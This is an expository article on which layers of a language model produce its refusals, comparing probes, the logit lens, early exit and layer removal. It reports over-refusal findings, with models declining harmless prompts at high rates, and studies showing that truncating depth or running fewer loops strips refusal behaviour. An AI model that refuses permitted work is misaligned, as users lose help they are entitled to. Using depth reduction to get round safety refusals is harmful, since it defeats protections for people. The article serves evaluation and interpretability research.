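# How many layers of a language model are needed to reproduce its refusals

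## Layers, refusals and the ways to shorten a network

A large language model continues a text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it runs the text so far through a stack of processing steps called layers. A typical model with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) has 28 to 40 layers. Developers train most such models to decline certain requests, and a refusal comes out of the same stack as any other answer. To find out how many layers a refusal needs, an experimenter can stop a 32-layer model after layer 10 and check whether the numbers at that point already show that the model is going to refuse. The experimenter can also have those ten layers write the answer by themselves and check whether it is a refusal.

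Researchers disagree about which layers determine whether a model refuses. Some locate the decision in an early part of the network that works like a classifier, and others in a band of middle layers. A third group holds that earlier layers detect harm and later ones determine the refusal. There is also evidence that the decision is spread over the first several words of the answer. The question also matters in practice, because shortened networks are cheaper to run and whoever runs them needs to know whether they still refuse. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, since stopping a computation partway requires access to the model's parameters.

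### From a prompt to the next word

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. Each layer in turn revises these vectors. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer's revision. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 1,600 numbers per vector and 48 layers, according to nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*.

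Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from elsewhere in the text: for each token, it computes a weighted mix of what the model holds for that token and the ones before it. To do so it uses two further vectors per token, a key and a value, which the layer derives from the token's hidden state. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it, every component reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $f_{\ell+1}$ is everything the next layer computes, then

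$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_{\ell+1}(h_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the output head multiplies the final hidden state by a large matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The output head uses only the last token's hidden state to predict the next token, but by then attention has moved information into it from the whole prompt.

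Each layer adds its output to a running total and the output head is linear, so the score of any candidate word, such as "Sorry", is a sum of the layers' contributions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses this to measure how much each component contributed directly to a prediction. But later contributions depend on earlier ones. Layer 20 computes its contribution from the combined output of layers 1 to 19, so removing layer 12 also changes what layer 20 adds.

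During prefill, a language model processes the whole prompt in one pass through its layers, and the result at the last token gives the first word of the answer. During decoding, it generates the remaining words one at a time, with another pass for each. A refusal can therefore begin with the first pass, before the model has written anything.

### What a refusal is

Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches a language model to continue text but gives it no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards by training the model on examples of requests and suitable replies. They often also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained to predict people's preferences, scores the answers, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score higher. This training adjusts the existing parameters so that a refusal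 becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request. It usually adds no separate filter or switch, so researchers need experiments to find where in the network refusals arise.

Refusals can look very uniform. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, GPT-4o refused 144 times without explanation, and 72% of those refusals were identical. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, did so 141 times, mostly with variants of "I can't fulfill that request." Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons.

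To study thousands of refusals, a researcher needs a program that labels them, and the simplest one searches for stock phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested this method on 200 answers from 32 models that two people had also labelled. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones in indirect language. A model trained to label refusals did much better, and agreed with the human consensus about as well as the two people agreed with each other. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found that phrase matching differed from GPT-4's labels by only 1.2% for Llama-3-70b and 2.4% for one version of GPT-3.5, which are older models with more formulaic refusals. Most experiments on depth use models of about that kind, so their labels are probably better than the figure of 41 in 94 suggests, but labelling errors can still make a shortened network look wrong when it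 isn't.

Models also refuse requests they should answer. Cui and colleagues define over-refusal as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. One of their examples is a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for them. They built a test of 80,000 harmless prompts that sound risky, with a harder subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had rejected. On the harder subset, Llama-2-7b refused 87.4% of the prompts, Llama-3-8b 69.3% and Llama-3.1-8B 31.0%. The problem persists in larger and newer systems. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless questions about biological research 91.7% of the time, though this figure comes from only 12 prompts with five trials each.

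Cui and colleagues compared 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones, so most models seemed to achieve safety through over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models and found practically no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. The two studies tested different sets of models and also measured different things. A mild, harmless reply to a hateful prompt counts as a failure to refuse in the first study but not as harmful compliance in the second. A refusal rate alone is therefore not very informative about a shortened model. It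 needs to be reported with the refusal rate on harmless prompts, and preferably with the rate of harmful compliance.

### Five ways to shorten a network

The simplest method, the "logit lens" (logits are the scores before softmax), needs no training. In 2020 nostalgebraist fed GPT-2's hidden states at intermediate layers directly into the model's output head, which gave next-word probabilities for each layer. This is equivalent to truncating the network after a given layer and reading off its prediction.

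The logit lens was not guaranteed to give sensible results, because training fits the output head only to the last layer. Nostalgebraist offers two reasons why it often does. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the vectors tend to keep the same format throughout the network. The usual training methods also penalise large parameters, which favours many small changes over one big one. But a network could in principle rotate its vectors at every layer, which would preserve all the information but make the lens's output gibberish. So if the logit lens shows no sign of a refusal at layer 8, the refusal may be absent there or in a form that the output head cannot use. A refinement called the tuned lens addresses this by applying a learned translation from each layer's format to the last layer's before using the output head. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), it gives better-calibrated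 predictions at the intermediate layers.

One can also discard the output head and train a new one, called a trained head or probe. The experimenter collects the hidden states at, say, layer 8 for a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, usually at the last token, and labels each prompt. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the hidden state. The classifier is often linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries with a threshold. Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Alignment*, used such heads to extract refusal classifiers from the early layers of several models.

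A trained head is more sensitive than the model's own, but its results are harder to interpret because it uses whatever in the vector helps predict the labels, whether or not the model uses it. The Bau Lab warns on a course page that probing results may not reflect how the model itself performs the task it was trained for. The choice of label also matters, because some studies label a prompt by whether the full model refused it and others by whether people consider it harmful. These labels differ on prompts that provoke over-refusal, so a probe trained to predict harm does not measure refusal on those prompts.

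Early exit truncates the network as the model runs, at a depth that can vary from token to token. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022), the system computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 after each layer. If the score reaches a threshold, the model outputs its current best guess; otherwise it goes on to the next layer. The paper tests three scores: the gap in probability between the two most probable words, the similarity between the hidden states of successive layers, and the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the early guess will match the final one.

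Stopping at different layers for different words creates a problem for attention. If the model stops processing one word at layer 5 but continues to layer 20 for the next, attention at layer 20 needs hidden states for the earlier word that the model never computed. Schuster and colleagues copy the layer-5 state up to the later layers, which introduces some error but did little damage on ordinary text. They also found that a wrong word near the start of an answer harms the whole answer more than one near the end, so they made the threshold for stopping early stricter at the start. Refusals mostly begin in the opening words, where this threshold is strictest.

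Layer removal and layer skipping both omit some layers but keep the final ones. Removal is permanent. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tests two removal methods on the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, one that deletes layers and one that merges them; each leaves 24 layers. Skipping happens as the model runs. *SafeDepth* proposes a system in which a small component called a router chooses, for each token at each layer, between the full layer and a small network trained to imitate its output. The router can choose differently in prefill and in decoding. Skipped layers still compute their keys and values so that later tokens can attend to them.

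The fifth way applies only to looped models, an unusual family also called recurrent-depth models. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times, so the operator can choose its depth when using it. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, write the rule as $h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$, where $x$ is the input and $f$ is the same function at every loop. They study the Ouro family, trained with four loops, and the Huginn family, trained with an average of 32. Running fewer loops is truncation with the model's own output head, but unlike in an ordinary network, the model's makers intend the depth to be adjustable.

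### Reading the decision and keeping the behaviour

These methods test different things. A trained head at layer 8 tests whether the decision to refuse is readable there, and the first eight layers compute exactly what they compute in the full model. Having a model with missing layers or loops write its own answer is a harder test, because the model has to produce a refusal and sustain it. The logit lens falls between the two because it uses the model's own head, but people usually apply it to one word at a time while the full network supplies the text.

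The two tests can give opposite results on the same model. Azizi and colleagues fitted a probe for harmful content to the hidden states of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. After the first of the model's four loops, the probe kept 98.5% of its above-chance ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts, but the model's ability to refuse the harmful ones and answer the others fell by almost half. Nearly all its answers were still fluent, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the drop. Someone using only the probe would have concluded that one loop was enough.

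Neither a successful probe nor the failure of a shortened model alone shows where the full model computes its refusal. A successful probe at layer 6 shows that the information is present there, but the model may not use it until layer 15, or at all. If a shortened model fails to reproduce the refusal, the missing layers may have computed it, or they may only have put an existing decision into a form that the output head can read. With skipping, it is also possible that the removed layer had no role in refusal but its absence garbled the input to a layer that did. To distinguish these possibilities, experimenters have to remove or restore one component, leave the others unchanged and observe the effect on the answers.

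### The scores, and what an empty classifier earns

Studies in this field report several different numbers, and they are easy to confuse.

Agreement is the share of prompts on which the shortened network gives the same verdict as the full model. The full model is the standard even where it is wrong. If Llama-2-7b refuses the shopkeeper, a truncated copy agrees only if it also refuses the shopkeeper.

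The F1 score also compares verdicts but ignores the prompts where both verdicts are "answer". With a refusal counted as positive, it is the number of refusals that the short classifier correctly predicts, divided by that number plus half of all its errors. A perfect classifier scores 1, but one that predicts "refuse" for every prompt can also score high. If the full model refuses 500 of 1,000 prompts, such a classifier gets 500 right and makes 500 errors, so its F1 is 500/(500 + 250) = 0.67. If the full model refuses 700 of them, the F1 rises to 700/(700 + 150) = 0.82. In general, if the full model refuses a share $p$ of the prompts, this classifier scores $2p/(1+p)$.

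| Share of prompts the full model refuses | Agreement of "always refuse" | F1 of "always refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A classifier can score well without using its input, a problem familiar in statistics. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) derives the best expected score such a classifier can get on many measures, and for F1 on one banking dataset it was 0.629. In refusal research, this baseline varies widely because the share of refused prompts depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in their OR-Bench test, while Cui and colleagues report 69.3% for the hard subset. A classifier that always predicts refusal would have an F1 of 0.20 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. If a report says that some early layers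 reproduce a model's refusals with an F1 of 0.85, readers therefore need the share of refusals to tell whether this is a real discovery or barely better than always predicting refusal.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It applies to a classifier that gives each prompt a score instead of a yes or no. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. An empty classifier gets 0.5 whatever the mix of prompts, and a perfect one gets 1. AUC doesn't measure whether the threshold for refusing is well placed. The scores can rank the prompts almost perfectly while a model that uses them to decide whether to refuse has its threshold set too high or too low.

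For models that write their own answers, Azizi and colleagues define the refusal gap as the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at full depth refuses 87.3% of the harmful prompts and 4.6% of the harmless ones, which gives a gap of 0.827. The gap is zero for a model that refuses everything or nothing. Azizi and colleagues report harmful compliance separately, because a model can fail to refuse a request without helping with it. The same model gives real help with 3.8% of harmful requests, and neither refuses nor helps with about 9%. This last share can grow when a network loses depth, since shallow models often ramble or repeat themselves, and an automatic judge may mistake on-topic rambling for help. Azizi and colleagues therefore discard an answer before scoring if more than a quarter of its three-word sequences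 are repeats, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs are the same word twice.

Most comparisons use relative depth, the number of layers used divided by the number in the full model. A relative depth of 20% is about six layers in a 32-layer model and eight in a 40-layer model. This measure works poorly for looped models such as Ouro, which repeats its entire stack of layers. One loop out of four counts as 25% depth even though the text has passed through every layer, while running the first quarter of an ordinary network leaves the parameters in the remaining layers unused.

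## How much depth ordinary predictions need

Suppose a 32-layer model's refusals are predictable after layer 10. To judge whether that is early, we need to compare it with the model's other predictions. The obvious comparison is the number of layers a model needs on ordinary text before its predicted next word matches the one it would produce at full depth. For two chat models from 2023, the average is roughly 60% to 75% of the layers. Several newer models seem to need a larger share, and the figure also depends on how one reads the intermediate layers.

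### Confidence-based early exit

Much of the research on this question grew out of early exit, and the method that Schuster and colleagues published in 2022 is still the usual starting point. Their models were small and are now obsolete, but the procedure has changed little: the system checks its confidence after each layer and stops once the score is high enough. If $c_t^i$ is the score after layer $i$ at position $t$ in the answer, and $\lambda_t$ is the threshold at that position, the exit layer is

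$$\ell_t = \min\{\, i : c_t^i \ge \lambda_t \,\},$$

or the last layer if no score reaches the threshold.

The threshold falls as the answer gets longer:

$$\lambda_t = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a base value, $N$ is the maximum length of the answer and $\tau$ sets the speed of the decline. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\tau = 4$, for example, the threshold starts at 0.82 and ends near 0.72. Schuster and colleagues use sample prompts to choose $\lambda$ so that, with a set probability such as 95%, the average difference between the early-exit answers and the full model's answers stays below a chosen tolerance. Their system ran up to three times as fast as the full model.

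Another test used an oracle, an ideal rule that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the full model's. On news summaries, it needed an average of 1.53 of 8 layers per token. Its summaries scored almost as well as the full model's on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text (38.24 against 38.32).

That is a relative depth of 19%, but the figure doesn't apply to today's chat models. Schuster and colleagues trained their models to predict words at every layer, while ordinary training scores only the last layer's predictions. Their model also had a separate encoder that had already processed the whole article at full depth, so the 1.53 layers cover only the part of the network that writes the summary.

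### The missing hidden states

When a token exits early, Schuster and colleagues copy its hidden state to the layers it skipped, and each of those layers computes its own keys and values from the copy. When they copied the already computed keys and values instead, the ROUGE-L score fell to 23.02.

Copying hidden states works less well in larger models and longer texts. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (Bae, Ko and colleagues, 2023) repeated the oracle test on several models. When summarizing dialogues, a small model lost 0.67 points and a large one lost 1.24. A model that wrote longer summaries, each covering several news articles, lost 7.99. The paper's alternative allows only one early exit point and queues the tokens that exit there. When a token needs the full depth, the system runs the upper layers for that token and the whole queue together.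 This computes the queued tokens' real hidden states instead of copying them, and parallel hardware processes all the tokens in about the time it takes to process one.

Tokens that stop at different layers are hard to process together, so early exit can reduce total throughput in services that process many requests at once (Bae, 2025, *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*).

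For a refusal, the missing states matter mainly from the second word on. If the system runs the prompt at full depth up to its last token, all the states needed for the first word of the answer are available. But an early exit at that first word skips states that the model would normally use to compute every later word.

### The optimal exit layer

*Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (Shan, Meng and colleagues, 2024) provides a better standard for ordinary chat models, because they are not trained for early exit. It defines a token's optimal exit layer as the earliest layer whose top prediction, read through the model's own output head, equals the final layer's. To measure this, Shan and colleagues ran two Llama 2 chat models at full depth for every token, which avoids copied states, and then checked where the match first appeared.

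| Task | Llama-2-7b-chat (32 layers) | Llama-2-13b-chat (40 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, ten language pairs | 23.49 (73%) | 25.50 (64%) |
| News summaries | 21.11 (66%) | 24.29 (61%) |
| Questions about stories | 20.67 (65%) | 23.47 (59%) |
| School mathematics | 20.56 (64%) | 24.45 (61%) |

These averages make the shortened network look better than it would be in practice, because finding the optimal layer requires the final answer. A working system has to rely on signals such as confidence, and the exit rules that Shan and colleagues tried on Llama 2 stopped far from the optimal layer. The definition is also lenient, because it ignores later changes in the prediction. If the right word ranks first at layer 12, loses its place at layer 15 and regains it at layer 25, the optimal exit layer is still 12.

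When Shan and colleagues let tokens exit at their optimal layers and filled in the skipped layers with copied states, the model produced good short translations, but on long ones it tended to repeat itself and fail to stop.

### Newer and larger models

Newer models seem able to skip a smaller share of their layers. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, let each model stop once a layer's scores for the whole vocabulary were similar enough to the final layer's. They set the similarity threshold to skip as many layers as possible while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy. Llama-2-7B could skip 4.69% of its layers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 2.13% on school mathematics. Llama-3-8B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-8B all stayed below 1% on both. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, was an exception, skipping 7.26% and 4.48%.

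Wei and colleagues' Llama 2 figures look incompatible with Shan and colleagues' table, which suggests that about a third of the layers are unnecessary. The difference probably comes from the exit rules. Shan and colleagues require only the same top word. Wei and colleagues use similarity across the whole vocabulary, which is a poor guide to whether the top word is right, so their threshold has to be very strict. Their percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models than as a limit on what early exit could save.

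In one comparison, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B approached its final predictions in later layers than the base version did. Developers also add refusals during instruction tuning, so a base model's exit depths probably underestimate how many layers are needed to reproduce a chat model's refusals.

The method used to read the layers matters at least as much as the model's age. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared the plain output head with a tuned lens, which applies a learned translation to each layer, on eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The tuned lens matched the model's final word at about 30% of positions after the first layer and at about 56% in the long middle stretch of the network. The plain output head matched it at about 1% in the first fifth of the layers, 3% to 10%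 in the middle and 30% to 50% in the last fifth. So a model truncated halfway can seem far from its final predictions when read through its own output head, even though a tuned lens would recover more than half of them. Some of the early matches, though, are probably easy guesses from the preceding word and don't show that the model has processed the context.

Larger models seem to use their layers in much the same proportions as small ones. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the predictions for later tokens but still affected the current one, so these layers seem mainly to refine the word the model is about to produce. They also fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one.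 Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model apparently spreads the same computation over more layers.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of layers in use stayed roughly stable across sizes, and neither training for long reasoning nor harder problems increased it much. When they applied the output head to intermediate layers, the five most probable words began to overlap noticeably with the model's final five only at 86% to 97% of the depth.

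These results mostly support comparing models by relative depth. However, Lombardo and colleagues found that the last phase, in which the output head becomes readable, takes nearly the same number of layers whatever the model's size, so it starts at a later relative depth in deeper models. Using a different measure, Wei and colleagues found more scope for early exit in larger models, especially those above 20 billion parameters. It is therefore unclear whether a refusal that settles at 40% of the depth of an 8-billion-parameter model would also settle at 40% in a much larger one.

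### Why easy words settle sooner

In the first layers, attention has gathered little context, so the best guess is a common word. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a tuned lens to observe this in four models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses, but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed roughly 80% of these early guesses of frequent tokens.

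When the next word is "the", the model's default guess is correct from early on. Function words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which have 32 layers each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20, because they depend on what the sentence is about and on facts that the model retrieves in its middle layers. An early match is weak evidence that the model has worked anything out, because many guesses of "the" at layer 5 are later replaced, and nothing at that layer distinguishes them from the ones that last.

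Shan and colleagues found nearly the reverse for translation from German to English. The average optimal exit layer was 25.65 for determiners such as "the" and 26.77 for punctuation, but 19.79 for nouns. They read the layers through the model's own output head, which probably explains part of the difference. The task may explain the rest, because a German sentence largely fixes the nouns of its translation but leaves some freedom over articles and commas. How easy a word is to predict therefore depends on the particular text, and its grammatical type is only a rough guide.

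Both studies found that the first token of a word or answer takes more layers to predict than the tokens after it. Shan and colleagues found this for words split into several tokens. Gupta and colleagues found it for three-token factual answers, such as "New York City", in Pythia-6.9B. The first token became the model's top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Predicting the first token requires selecting the answer, and the other tokens mostly follow from it.

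Similarly, when a question has a fixed set of answers (A, B, C and D, say), those answers rise to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the later layers determine which one ranks first. Gupta and colleagues checked this by taking a hidden state from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserting it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice exam question. When they inserted it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they inserted it at a late layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative".

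The opening of a refusal shares features with both cases, because it is the first token of the answer and only a few openings are plausible. By analogy, it probably settles later than the average word, but none of these experiments measured refusals.

### What an average hides

Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, studied how much depth a model needs for the particular questions its users ask. Kaplan collected seven sets of 60 prompts and fitted a small linear map that converts the hidden state at half depth into a form the output head can use. A token exits there if its probability exceeds a threshold, which Kaplan set separately for each kind of prompt. Kaplan required 90% of the tokens that exited early to be among the full model's most probable choices, those that together hold 90% of the probability.

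With Qwen2.5-1.5B, 96% of tokens could exit at half depth in arithmetic word problems, 57% in customer-service replies, 22% in English explanations of everyday topics and 8% in Chinese explanations of the same topics. The average exit depth for "ordinary text" therefore depends heavily on which text the experimenter picks.

The savings in time were modest, because checking the confidence is itself expensive. On Qwen2.5-7B, with one threshold of 0.85 for all prompts, generation ran an estimated 1.13 to 1.38 times as fast. The losses could be severe. Kaplan gave three models 60 new arithmetic problems, all of which they solved at full depth:

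| Model | Full depth | Early exit, threshold 0.7 | Early exit, threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

When Qwen2.5-7B solved only 12 problems, 87.4% of its early tokens still counted as acceptable by the usual measure of quality, the highest share for any of the seven kinds of prompt. A typical answer had about 200 tokens, and perhaps five of them contained the result. Errors in those five make the answer wrong but hardly change an average over 200.

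A refusal can depend on even fewer words. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and the first needs all 32 layers while the others need 20. The average exit depth is 20.06, almost the same as the 20 it would be if the first token also needed only 20 layers. Yet if exiting too early changes the first token from "Sorry" to "Sure", the rest of the answer is likely to change too, since each new token depends on the ones before it.

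Early-exit systems also tend to use more layers for the opening words, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when those words come from a shallow layer. Schuster and colleagues set their strictest exit threshold for the opening words, and in the Llama 2 examples that Shan and colleagues print, the first four tokens always run at full depth.

Even the exact exit layer of the first word can mislead. Many refusals begin with "I", as in "I can't fulfill that request", but so do helpful answers such as "I'd be happy to help". "I" is also a common word that an early layer might predict by default. A match at layer 5 would then show that the model will start with "I", but not whether it will refuse.

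## The view that an early part of the network acts as a refusal classifier

The first word of an answer is an ambiguous sign of refusal, and a model's own output head works poorly on early layers. Training a new head to predict whether the model refuses avoids both problems. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues did this in a paper released in January 2025 and since revised. For four chat models, they could predict most of each model's refusals using only about the first fifth of its layers.

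Their explanation is that alignment, the training that makes a model follow guidelines such as safety rules, embeds a safety classifier in the model. This classifier occupies only part of the network and determines whether the model refuses or complies. If they are right, the layers after it serve other purposes, such as determining the wording of the answer.

Any model that refuses some prompts and answers others is loosely a classifier, since it sorts prompts into two groups. The more specific hypothesis is that the decision to refuse or answer is already present after a certain layer, where a very simple rule can extract it.

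### The formal condition

Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the full model refuses prompt $x$ and 0 if it complies. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the last token's hidden state after $\ell$ layers, and let $g$ be a simple rule that turns a hidden state into a 0 or a 1. In this simplified notation, the first $\ell$ layers contain the whole classifier if

$$g(h_\ell(x)) = V(x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

This condition requires perfect agreement with the full model, including its mistakes. Nobody can check every possible prompt, so the experiments measure how close the agreement is on a sample.

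The rule $g$ has to be simple because a powerful one could compute what the missing layers would have computed, and the result would reveal little about the layers that remain. The condition also covers only verdicts, and two systems can return the same verdicts on a thousand prompts for quite different reasons.

### How the extraction works

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues first run the full model on every prompt at temperature 0, so it always picks the most probable next token and gives each prompt one fixed answer. With random sampling, the model might refuse a borderline prompt on one run and answer it on the next, leaving no single outcome to predict.

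A separate classifier labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The experimenters then discard everything after layer $\ell$, run the prompts through the layers that are left and record the last token's hidden state $h$. A trained head then computes

$$p = \sigma(Ah + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $A$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1, so $p$ is an estimated probability of refusal. If $p$ exceeds a threshold, the head predicts a refusal. The experimenters choose the threshold on the training data, so it need not be 0.5.

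The study tests each head by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the prompts into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Testing on unseen prompts is essential because a linear head with more weights than training examples can almost always fit those examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. A hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries, each with its own weight in the head, while four fifths of the study's larger dataset is only 832 prompts.

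Repeating the procedure for different values of $\ell$ gives a curve of agreement against depth.

### Agreement from a fifth of the depth

The four models are Meta's Llama 2 7B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, Google's Gemma 7B and IBM's Granite 3.1 8B. One set of prompts combines the 520 harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench with 520 harmless ones. The other contains 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues built to measure over-refusal.

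When Noirot Ferrand and colleagues trained and tested the heads on the same dataset, the F1 score exceeded 0.8 from about 20% of the way through the network, or roughly six layers in Llama 2 7B. Scores were about 5% lower on OR-Bench, which is harder because many of its harmless prompts share vocabulary with harmful ones.

This looks early next to ordinary next-word prediction, for which Shan and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-chat needed about two thirds of its layers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the model's own output head had to pick the right word out of tens of thousands, while a trained head only has to choose between two classes.

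### Against a classifier that always refuses

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues report enough counts to calculate how many prompts each full model refused, and from that the F1 score of a classifier that always predicts refusal.

| Model | AdvBench set: refusals out of 1,040 | F1 of "always refuse" | OR-Bench: refusals out of 1,000 | F1 of "always refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 491 | 0.64 | 485 | 0.65 |
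| Granite 3.1 8B | 514 | 0.66 | 537 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 534 | 0.68 | 566 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 7B | 590 | 0.72 | 707 | 0.83 |

On the AdvBench set, a score above 0.8 clearly beats the empty classifier for all four models, though the margin is smaller than it looks from the score alone. The same is true on OR-Bench for Gemma, Granite and Qwen, but not for Llama 2. The empty classifier, which always predicts refusal, scores 0.83 there, so a truncated classifier could pass 0.8 without having learned anything. If a truncated classifier scored exactly 0.8, with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, it would agree with the full model on about 72% of the prompts, compared with 71% for the empty classifier.

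The drop of about 5% between the datasets also understates the decline, because the empty classifier does better on OR-Bench for every model. If a head for Llama 2 scored 0.90 on the AdvBench set and 5% less, or 0.855, on OR-Bench, its lead over the empty classifier would shrink from 0.18 to 0.03.

A score of 0.8 also falls short of the equality that the hypothesis requires, although it shows that something in the early layers predicts refusal well. For Gemma on the AdvBench set, if errors are again split evenly, it means that the truncated network at this depth differs from the full model on about 196 of 1,040 prompts, or nearly one in five.

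### Prompt features

The empty classifier is the weakest baseline. A stronger one would take the words of the prompt as input, but not the model's hidden states, and could learn that prompts containing certain words tend to be refused. If it predicted refusals as well as the trained head, the hidden states would have added nothing that couldn't be learned from the text.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, ran this comparison on a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer a factual question because it doesn't know the answer. Using a benchmark of 784 questions, Kazei compared each probe with four classifiers that have no access to the model. The first uses the words of the question, and the second uses numerical features of its text. The third adds the subject area, and the fourth adds a human estimate of the question's difficulty.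 Kazei counts only the probe's margin over the best of the four as the hidden state's contribution.

A probe that predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly beat the best text-based classifier by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. A probe that separated refusals from wrong answers had a larger advantage, at 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but its 2.2-point margin on Llama 3.2 3B was again within the noise. Kazei also notes that using the best layer slightly favours the probe, because the best probe is chosen from 29 and the best text-based classifier from only four.

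Text-based classifiers would probably do well on AdvBench too, since its harmful requests are blunt and the harmless ones had to come from elsewhere. A head that recognised only a prompt's topic could therefore score highly there, and detecting this would require tests on another dataset or on altered prompts.

### An earlier finding, and an awkward control

Researchers had observed that early layers separate harmful from harmless prompts before the extraction method existed. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from five families. It used weak classifiers, a linear one and a small neural network with 100 units, so that any success would be due to the hidden states and not to the classifier. Accuracy approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% within a few more.

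In a second test, the classifiers had to sort prompts into three groups: harmless, openly harmful, and harmful but disguised. The linear classifier's accuracy rose as follows.

| Model | Before the first layer | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat (32 layers) | 0.313 | 0.853 | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct (32 layers) | 0.313 | 0.758 | 0.911 | 0.993 |
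| Mistral-7b-v0.1 (32 layers) | 0.313 | 0.391 | 0.884 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3-70b-Instruct (80 layers) | 0.313 | 0.722 | 0.822 | 0.971 |

The identical figures in the first column probably come from the chat format, which ends every prompt with the same token. That token's vector is the same for every prompt until attention adds information from the rest of the text, so the classifier can't use it to tell prompts apart before then.

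Six layers are 19% of Llama-3-8b's depth but 7.5% of Llama-3-70b's. Separating these prompts seems to take a small, fairly constant number of layers across model sizes, so a result at "20% relative depth" in 7-billion-parameter models may not hold at the same percentage in models of other sizes.

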